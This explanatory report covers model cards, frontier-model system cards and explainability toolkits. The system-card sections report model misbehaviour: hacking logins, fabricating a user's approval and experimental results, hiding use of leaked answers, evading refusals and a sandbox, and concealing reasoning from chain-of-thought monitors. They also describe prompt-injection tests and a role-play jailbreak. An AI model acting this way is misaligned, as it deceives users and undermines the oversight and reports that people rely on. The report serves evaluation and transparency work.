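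*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) proposes replacing the ethics section with two new ones. The first, on trustworthiness, would cover reliability, safety and security, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, topics taken from guidance by a European Commission expert group, the OECD and NIST. The second, on the risk environment and risk management, would cover the original ethics topics.

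The new accountability questions would be useful to people the model affects because they cover how to contest a decision and who is liable for harm, which the 2018 prompts do not. The fairness question is weaker, since a supplier can answer it by describing its strategies against bias without reporting any results. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord had no real cards in the new format to show. The company ModelCard.ai partly funded their paper.

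Mitchell and colleagues write that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of the people who create it. They thought it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or not, and also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. Many suppliers also leave sections blank.

### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues completed two example cards. One covers a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto developed in 2018. They used CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. The developers intended the detector for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures or describing photographs to blind people. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the labels recorded only how a face looked.

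The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant factors, but gives results only for gender and age, which annotators had judged from appearance with only two options for each. No public smiling dataset had labels for the other factors. A deployer therefore can't learn from the card whether the model works equally well on darker skin, although Mitchell and colleagues knew from other research that unequal performance was a likely problem.

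"Model Cards for Model Reporting" reports all four error rates for a smile-detection model at a threshold of 0.5, where they range from 4% to 14%. Its 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the test results and measuring how much the rates vary. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so the model's smile detections were wrong more often for them. Men overall had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed a larger share of their smiles.

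The high false discovery rate for older men could arise even with an ordinary false positive rate, if fewer of them were smiling in the photographs. It therefore doesn't prove that the model is more prone to label their unsmiling faces as smiling. A reader with all the error rates can check by solving Chouldechova's formula for the prevalence, which here is the share of older men who were smiling. The two rates are easy to confuse, and the card's own description of the false discovery rate sounds more like the false positive rate.

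### The toxicity classifier

The other card covers a classifier from Perspective, a free service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, intended it to help human moderators, not to moderate automatically. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the team had found that the model did well on its test data and had audited the human raters' labels. Users still found that it gave high scores to harmless comments containing identity terms, such as "I am a gay man."

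Mitchell and colleagues used a metric called pinned AUC to compare versions 1 and 5 on artificial comments, made by inserting identity terms into template sentences. The tester mixes comments that contain a given term with an equal number drawn from the whole test set, then measures how often a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one. If harmless comments with the word "gay" score as high as toxic comments in general, pinned AUC falls. Version 1 did badly on "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and version 5's results were much more even across terms. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) at Jigsaw published figures for versions 1 and 6 in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*.

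| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 |

They also found that the metric, pinned AUC, is reliable only if every term has the same proportion of toxic comments. When they removed half of the non-toxic comments containing "gay" from the test set, version 1's result for that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. The proportions are equal in the template test set but rarely in real comments, so a deployer that repeated the test on its own comments could not compare its results with the card's.

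The card reported results by identity terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race, but not by the writer's dialect or language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found the classifier disproportionately flagged African-American English and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training comments, so outsiders could measure such disparities but not explain them.

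Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a version number or a list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted an updated card with each release, but a new card helps only users who can tell which release they are using.

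Hartmann and colleagues caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own bias tests, so Perspective's failures are unusually well documented. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Nobody will be able to run new tests on it after that, but Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

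## System cards for general-purpose models

The 2018 model card suits a model with one task, such as detecting smiles. A general-purpose model can write programs, answer medical questions and operate a computer through its screen. Its supplier can't list every use, and for many uses can't measure performance just by counting errors.

A general-purpose model often works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of giving one answer. Its behaviour then depends on those tools, its instructions and the filters around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains an extreme example. The two products have the same trained parameters and differ only in their safeguards. When a filter on Fable 5.1 detects a risky request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The security company Gray Swan tested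 Fable 5.1 as a coding agent with prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A document that covered only Fable 5.1's parameters would therefore have missed the weakness that customers face.

OpenAI first published a system card for a general-purpose language model in March 2023, with GPT-4. It ran to dozens of pages and covered the model's dangers, tests by outside experts and the changes OpenAI had made. Anthropic called its documents model cards until 2025. System cards have become much longer since 2023. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's June 2026 card was 319 pages long.

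### The parts of a card

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has about 210 pages. Its table of contents gives these lengths for the main parts:

| Part | Pages |
|---|---:|
| Introduction, including the training summary | 3 |
| Catastrophic risks, measured against company thresholds | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Responses to harmful requests, and bias | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 13 |
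| Alignment: whether the model behaves as intended | 49 |
| Model welfare: the model's own possible interests | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, covers much of the same ground in a different order.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the training summary short. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, with a cutoff of June 2026. OpenAI mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. Neither company gives the amount of data or its breakdown by language, both of which IBM disclosed for Granite, so a deployer can't use the summaries to guess where the models are weak. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary from earlier versions.

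The capability results cover subjects from software engineering to organic chemistry. Anthropic generally takes rival models' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards, so test conditions may differ between the models in a table. The scoring method also affects results, as OpenAI's health tests show. HealthBench Professional grades answers for clinicians against lists of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. The older GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers, and its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI publishes both the raw and adjusted scores.

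The 2018 model card was mainly meant to report results for separate groups of people, but such results are now a small part of system cards. Anthropic's system card has seven pages on bias and integrity, which include political even-handedness and a benchmark for stereotypes in answers. This kind of benchmark measures how a model treats the groups mentioned in a question, not whether it makes more mistakes for users who belong to those groups.

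### Dangerous capabilities and company thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The companies' system cards report which levels a new model has reached.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

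Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for CB-1. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In the last test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, and even "low concern" requires all ten. Anthropic doubts this test and plans to drop it, because the grading may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, but treated it as if it had and applied the corresponding safeguards, so small errors in these scores matter less.

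The CB-2 decision depended more on judgement. Biology experts who tried to plan an attack with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

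Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 despite that result, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. For example, Anthropic's specialists had noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model did not flag.

Mowshowitz agreed when Anthropic made the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November, but complained that nobody could tell what higher score would have changed it. He disagreed with Anthropic about another threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In September, Anthropic had said Mythos 5.1 was below that threshold because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Shortly before Mowshowitz's review, the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9,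 and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too close to 2 to establish whether the pace has doubled, and it doesn't measure how close the model is to replacing researchers.

OpenAI's most serious finding about Astra was its hacking ability, which it rated "Critical". Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before release, OpenAI responded to the rating by encrypting copies of the model, restricting its early use by staff and pausing work that did not meet the new security rules.

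### Behaviour that outsiders could not have seen

For its alignment tests, Anthropic had other AI models conduct about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Another test, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure from a user or from a system prompt, a deployer's standing instructions to the model. Because it includes pressure from users, the test is relevant to sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On MASK, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models, mainly because it obeyed system prompts more often. For example, it would assert that the moon landing was faked after noting in its reasoning that this was false but probably did little harm.

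Some of the most useful disclosures in system cards concern training. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 on computer-use tasks, a few of which began at a login screen but supplied no password. Guessing common passwords such as "admin123" sometimes worked, so the training rewarded it. Anthropic then tested its models in environments without this fault. Every model tried to guess login details in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20%. An audit found that around half of the computer-use training environments rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. Anthropic has temporarily removed these environments from future training, but Mythos 5.1 had already learned from them. Deployers that let Mythos 5.1 control a computer should limit which accounts it can access.

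Anthropic also monitors how its models behave when used inside the company. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it by fabricating a quotation from the user. Anthropic found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 cases in ten million outputs, and a false approval can do harm whatever the motive.

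Anthropic found a much more common problem in coding tasks where someone had left the answer in the project's files. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. In those cases, a programmer reading the model's final message would probably think it had solved the problem itself. Anthropic noted that most recent Claude models did about as badly or worse, and that the sample was small.

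OpenAI reported large improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in several tests of whether a model respects restrictions:

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

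OpenAI built the hacking test after an incident involving the platform Hugging Face, in which problems of this kind were central. It warns that a result of zero does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The 19% may be the most useful figure for a deployer, although OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its outer safeguards were off.

OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitoring relies partly on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Astra can control this text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so part of the drop could come from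 Astra revealing less. This problem affects the tests in the table less when they record actions, such as an attack on a forbidden target.

### Evidence from inside the model

The wording of a false statement may not show whether the model had any internal sign that it was false. Anthropic therefore also examined activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that converts the activations at one point in a text into a description in ordinary words. An AI investigator looked for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written, and people reviewed the resulting groups of cases.

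In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two versions. It reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tool for running code. The autoencoder's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was aware it had not run the simulation.

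The lack of a tool alone proves the report false. The activations add evidence that the model represented it as false. This matters because a model that has misunderstood its tools may need clearer information about them, whereas one that knowingly invents results needs different training. But another trained system produced the descriptions of the activations, and it can make mistakes. The activations also came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, mostly in conversations that monitoring had already flagged, so they can't establish how often the released model fabricates results. Anthropic concluded that the problems it found this way resembled those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment.

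The method also cast doubt on some good behaviour. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and suggested turning to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, yet the descriptions of the model's activations included "reward-model scoring example". If the model represented the conversation as a test, it might behave differently with a real user. This problem, called evaluation awareness, affects many of the tests in system cards.

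Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section for analyses of the model's activations. Outsiders can't repeat these analyses on a model whose parameters are secret.

### Safeguards, outside tests and release

A system card should let readers distinguish the protection a model provides from the protection its supplier adds around it. Anthropic did this for Fable 5.1 in a second prompt injection test, which used a stronger automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without an extra filter that inspects the material an agent receives from its tools, and in 12.80% with it. With the filter on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, given 200 attempts at each. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because real attackers rarely know the target so well or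 get so many attempts.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but an outside partner found a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed. The partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other files. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used this route to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity because the model did not hide its actions or change anything outside the test.

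The card also includes an unusual review by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 called it "an accurate and unusually candid summary", but noted that staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations, which the draft covered only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it could not describe them without a third party's permission and considered them less concerning. A supplier's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but its review disclosed an omission that readers would not otherwise have known about.

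After these tests, Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released Astra broadly despite the "Critical" rating, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. It also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' versions of Astra use tools.

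### Comparing suppliers

In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, published in Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense model and system cards into trading cards. The 22 they collected contain about 476,000 words, an average of about 21,600 each. They give a higher average of 30,700 words per system card, which may leave out the shorter documents that suppliers call model cards.

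Anthropic's documents were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for Astra, has about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the online version of the collection. Google has sometimes split its documentation. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a short model card and put the dangerous-capability results in a separate report. Meta's card for Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025, consisted mostly of training figures, benchmark scores and advice to developers on safeguards. xAI, the maker of Grok, documented its models the least. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

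Some suppliers' system cards concentrate on benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests or to the decision to release. Some report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even when two suppliers use the same benchmark, they may choose different questions, tools or amounts of reasoning. The best models all score near the maximum on many older benchmarks, so those benchmarks no longer separate them. New tests solve that problem but make it harder to compare a model with its predecessors.

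Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark allows a nearly direct comparison of Fable 5.1 and Astra. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra. But the number of attacks differed slightly (1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI), and each company tested its model with its own safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards included switching to older models, which happened in 23% of runs. Fable 5.1 looks more resistant as a product, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the model itself.

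### Late and missing cards

In 2025, several suppliers released models without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its model card in mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Before the card was published, users could not read the results of those tests.

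OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not at the frontier. Under this approach, the supplier decides which models are advanced enough to need a system card, but a less capable model may still have weaknesses that matter to a deployer.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. During the gap, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release. They worked for competitors, but the missing document was easy for anyone to confirm.

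The largest suppliers published more regularly in 2026, when some disclosure was becoming a legal duty. Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each model release, and OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day it released the model. Free Systems has entries for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, all from August or September 2026.

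## Explainability toolkits and what they add to the documents

One question in the FactSheet template is "Are the service outputs explainable and/or interpretable?" Arnold and colleagues also want the supplier to say how it explains the outputs, whom the explanations are for and whether it has checked them with people. For their fictitious fingerprint service, the answer is only "No." An employee who can't open the door can't find out whether the cause was a cut finger, a dirty sensor or a mistyped number.

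A supplier that wants to answer "yes" needs evidence, which usually comes from an explainability toolkit. This is a software library that computes explanations of a model's outputs or fits models that people can read directly. IBM released one such library, AI Explainability 360, in 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the library and has five authors in common with the FactSheet paper.

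### Choosing an explanation for a reader

The toolkit began with eight methods and had ten by the time of a later review, *AI Explainability 360* (2021). Arya and colleagues sort such methods with a short series of questions. The first is whether the reader wants to understand the data or the model. If it is the model, the next questions are whether the reader wants an explanation of one output (a local explanation) or of the model's behaviour as a whole (a global one), and whether people can understand the model directly or need a separate program to explain it after training (a post hoc explanation).

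They apply these questions to a bank that uses a complex model to recommend which loans to approve.

| Reader | What the reader wants to know | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Whether one recommendation is justified | Similar past applicants and what happened to their applications |
| Refused applicant | Why the model refused and what would change that | The features that matter most for this refusal |
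| Bank executive | Whether the model is generally sensible | A second, simpler model that imitates the first |

Each explanation leaves something out. Similar past approvals show that the model is consistent, but those loans may have been mistakes too. The executive sees a simple model that approximates the complex one making the recommendations. If the two match on 95% of applications, the simple model does not reliably explain the other 5%, which may include the unusual cases an executive should worry about.

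Another method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, learns from past decisions and the reasons people wrote for them, then gives a decision and a reason for each new case. The reasons are easy to follow because they use the loan officers' language. But the method has learned which reason usually goes with which kind of case, so the reason it gives may not describe how it reached the decision.

### Models that people can read

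Some models need no separate explanation. For example, Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation, a method in the IBM toolkit, produces a short rule. For a lender, the rule might predict default if an applicant has missed at least three payments and has had credit for less than two years, or if the applicant's debts exceed 80% of the credit limit. The "or" separates two clauses, and an applicant satisfies a clause by meeting all its conditions.

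The method first turns every input into yes-or-no conditions, such as "at least three missed payments". It then looks for the set of clauses with the lowest total penalty. Each missed defaulter and each wrongly flagged good payer adds to the penalty. To limit complexity, each clause and each condition within it also adds a fixed amount. Suppose there are 1,000 past applicants, so that one error adds 0.001, and that each clause and each condition also adds 0.001. A clause with two conditions then adds as much as three errors. If it catches 12 more defaulters and wrongly flags 5 good payers, it removes a net 7 errors and is worth adding.

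With 50 conditions there are more than a quadrillion possible clauses, so the program can't try them all. It starts with a few and solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of clauses. From the solution it calculates a weight for each defaulter, which is how much the total penalty would fall if the rule no longer had to catch that person. The program uses these weights to search for new clauses that would lower the penalty, adds them and solves the problem again. When it finds no more, it picks whole clauses from those it has collected.

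The original version of this method needs specialised optimisation software that many users can't afford. IBM's toolkit replaces it with a search that keeps only the most promising candidates at each stage, five by default. In tests by Arya and colleagues, the resulting rules were worse than the original's but better than those of earlier methods. The search can also stop too soon, because it may miss a better clause that exists.

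The main method in InterpretML, a Microsoft toolkit, is the Explainable Boosting Machine. It builds a type of generalized additive model, which computes a separate score for each input and adds the scores up. A reader can therefore see how age affects the result on one curve, income on another, and so on. The developers, Jenkins, Nori and colleagues (2026), say in *interpret*, the toolkit's package for the programming language R, that the method makes these models as accurate as more complex ones.

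A deployer that receives a readable model can check every rule or curve against the law and its own experience. A readable model can still be wrong, however, and a supplier may refuse to publish a rule that applicants could exploit.

### What must be present and what must be absent

In Arya and colleagues' example, an applicant named Bob wants to know why the bank refused him and what he could do about it. The Contrastive Explanations Method gives him a pertinent positive, which is the least that has to be present for the model to give the same output, and a pertinent negative, which is the smallest addition or increase that would change that output.

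Suppose Bob has missed five payments and has had credit for three years. The program finds a pertinent positive by searching for the smallest values, none above Bob's own, that still lead to a refusal. Three missed payments, for example, might have been enough. It finds a pertinent negative by searching for the smallest increase that turns the refusal into an approval, such as two more years of credit history.

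The toolkit also gives each feature in a pertinent negative an importance score of 1 − *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the required change in standard deviations. A change of half a standard deviation scores 0.39 and a change of two scores 0.86. A high score therefore means that the required change is large, not that the feature is the easiest place for Bob to start. Making the changes also does not guarantee him a loan in two years, since the supplier may have retrained the model by then.

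This method needs access to the model's internals, so a bank that reaches its scoring service over the internet can't run it. The supplier would have to compute the explanations and include them with each decision.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The popular SHAP library does this with a rule from game theory, devised by Lloyd Shapley to share a team's winnings among its members. Imagine the features joining one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the average amount by which it changes the output when it joins, taken over all possible orders:

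φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*n* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the features in *S*. The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

A model might estimate a borrower's risk of default as 0.2 with neither of two features, 0.5 with only missed payments, 0.3 with only a short credit history and 0.8 with both. Missed payments add 0.3 when added first and 0.5 when added second, so their contribution is the average, 0.4. A short credit history adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its contribution is 0.2. Together the contributions account for the whole rise of 0.6. A loan officer might read that missed payments added 0.4 to the risk and a short credit history added 0.2.

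On its own, one feature adds 0.3 and the other adds 0.1. The remaining 0.2 arises only when both are present. The Shapley rule splits that 0.2 equally between them, so the loan officer can't tell from the two resulting numbers that the features interact.

A program that computes these values also needs a way to leave a feature out, since most models can't run with an input missing. It may substitute a fixed value such as zero, values from other people's records, or values typical of people who resemble the applicant in other ways. The choice affects the results when features are correlated. If education predicts income and the model uses only income, the last option can still attribute part of the prediction to education. Seven features have 128 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so programs usually estimate the contributions from a sample. Suppliers that document SHAP values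 should therefore state how they replaced the omitted features and how many combinations they sampled.

### Testing an explanation against the model

Arya and colleagues compared their toolkit with eight others and found that only theirs had metrics for the quality of an explanation. One of its two metrics, faithfulness, tests whether the features that an explanation rates as important matter to the model. The program replaces each feature in turn with a neutral base value, records the model's confidence in its original output, and then restores the feature. Faithfulness is the correlation between the importance scores and these confidence levels, with the sign reversed, and the best possible score is 1.

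| Feature | Importance in the explanation | Model's confidence without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Credit history | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.1 | 0.8 |

This invented explanation has a faithfulness of 1 because the drops in confidence are exactly proportional to the importance scores. Swapping the scores for missed payments and credit history would reduce faithfulness to 0.5.

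The user chooses the base value that replaces each feature, so a supplier could try several values and report the best score. The metric also works poorly when two features carry the same information. Replacing either one barely changes the output, because the model can still rely on the other, so an explanation that correctly gives both high importance will score badly. Even a perfect score shows only that the explanation fits the model, and the model may be wrong.

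### Toolkits for fairness, security and model cards

IBM built separate toolkits for the FactSheet's questions on fairness and attacks. It donated both, along with AI Explainability 360, to the LF AI Foundation, which hosts open-source AI projects, according to the foundation's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020). AI Fairness 360 measures differences between groups in a dataset or in a model's outputs and offers ways to reduce them. When IBM donated it, the toolkit had around 70 metrics and 11 bias-reduction algorithms, according to AI Business' *Three projects move under the wing of the open source organization*. A deployer should ask which of these metrics the supplier computed and why it reported the ones it did.

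The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox simulates attacks on models. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists four kinds: evasion (altered inputs), poisoning (corrupted training data), extraction and inference. A supplier can report how often each attack succeeded, but a model that resists the toolbox's attacks may still fail against new ones.

Captum explains models built with PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* names model developers and interpretability researchers as Captum's main audiences, but also suggests that companies could use it to tell people why they were recommended a particular film.

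Google's Model Card Toolkit helps developers produce model cards but does not compute explanations. Google built it because the cards took "substantial time and effort" to create, according to Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*. TensorFlow's *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (2020) describes its three parts: a fixed list of fields, a program that displays them as a card, and a component that fills in what it can from stored records of how the developers made the model. Someone still has to write the sections the records don't cover, such as the uses the supplier considers out of scope.

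A deployer may want to repeat a supplier's analysis years later, which is difficult if nobody maintains the software.

| Toolkit | What it can show a deployer | Latest recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Which inputs or internal parts of a neural network influenced an output | Version 0.9.0, April 2026 |
| InterpretML | How each input raises or lowers a readable model's prediction | Version 0.7.7, March 2026 |
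| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | How well a model withstands known attacks | Code change, November 2025 |
| AI Explainability 360 | Rules, similar cases or contrasts, depending on the reader | Code change, about February 2025 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Differences between groups in data or outputs | Code change, December 2024 |
| Model Card Toolkit | Stored facts about a model, arranged as a card | Archived, September 2024 |

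piwheels' *captum* and *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) give the releases of Captum and InterpretML. The dates for AI Explainability 360 and AI Fairness 360 come from entries that ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, last refreshed in May 2025, so there may have been later changes. The Model Card Toolkit is certainly dormant. Its developers last changed the code in July 2023, by the same index's record, and Google then handed the project to volunteers, as codesue, in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, announced.

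The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is still popular, with about 27,700 downloads in 30 days according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. But its latest version dates from July 2025, and Beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated assessment, classifies the project as "dying". releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* also records a critical security flaw in every version up to that one. When one component loads a model file for robustness testing, hidden code in the file can run on the tester's computer. Deployers should avoid opening an unfamiliar supplier's model this way.

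### Explaining a language model's answers

Attribution is harder for language models because both the input and the output are text. SHAP scores every input token for every output token, so a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer produce 50,000 scores. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM's newer toolkit, which instead scores whole words, sentences or paragraphs for their effect on a phrase or sentence of the answer. The toolkit has three methods.

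MExGen removes parts of the prompt and measures how much the answer changes. It starts with large units such as sentences, then divides the most important ones into phrases and tests those, so a long document needs many fewer queries. If the supplier reveals the probabilities of output tokens, MExGen checks how likely the original answer remains after each removal. Otherwise, it compares the text of the new answer with the original. A doctor could use it to see which sentence in a patient's file a recommendation depends on. If that sentence concerns a different drug, the doctor has good reason to reject the recommendation.

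CELL looks for small changes to the prompt that would change the answer in a specified way, for example so that the new answer contradicts the old one. This can show a deployer how sensitive an answer is to wording. Like MExGen, it can work with only the model's text output.

Token Highlighter needs access to the model's internals. It measures how strongly each token affects the likelihood of a given response, such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." Wei and colleagues demonstrate it on a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The prompt casts the model as a warrior who must train recruits in self-defence, then asks how to teach them to harm their attackers. The request about harming attackers scores 0.19, and the two sentences that set the scene score 0.15 and 0.14. That request ranks first, but the small gap would hardly justify blocking it and keeping the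 other sentences.

These methods relate a model's output to its input and do not describe the computation in between. Researchers can study that computation in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for its Gemma 3 models, includes sparse autoencoders, which express the activations at one point in the model as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme developed circuit-tracer, an open-source library that draws a graph of how features influence one another on the way to an output. The user can then suppress a feature and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

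A deployer of an open-weight model could use such tools to investigate whether an applicant's nationality affects an answer that never mentions it. The evidence would be suggestive at best, because the feature names are interpretations, the combinations of features only approximate the model's activations, and each graph covers a single prompt. A deployer of a closed model has to rely on whatever internal analysis the supplier includes in its system card.

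### Methods that disagree

Different attribution methods can give different numbers for the same output even when each works correctly. The two-feature model from earlier illustrates this:

| How the method measures a feature | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adds it when no other feature is present | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Averages over all orders, as SHAP does | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Removes it when all features are present | 0.5 | 0.3 |

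The methods differ only in how much of the interaction they assign to each feature. *GRANITE* (2026) names interactions and correlated features as the two main sources of disagreement. It proposes dividing the data into regions where both have little influence, so that the explanations become more consistent.

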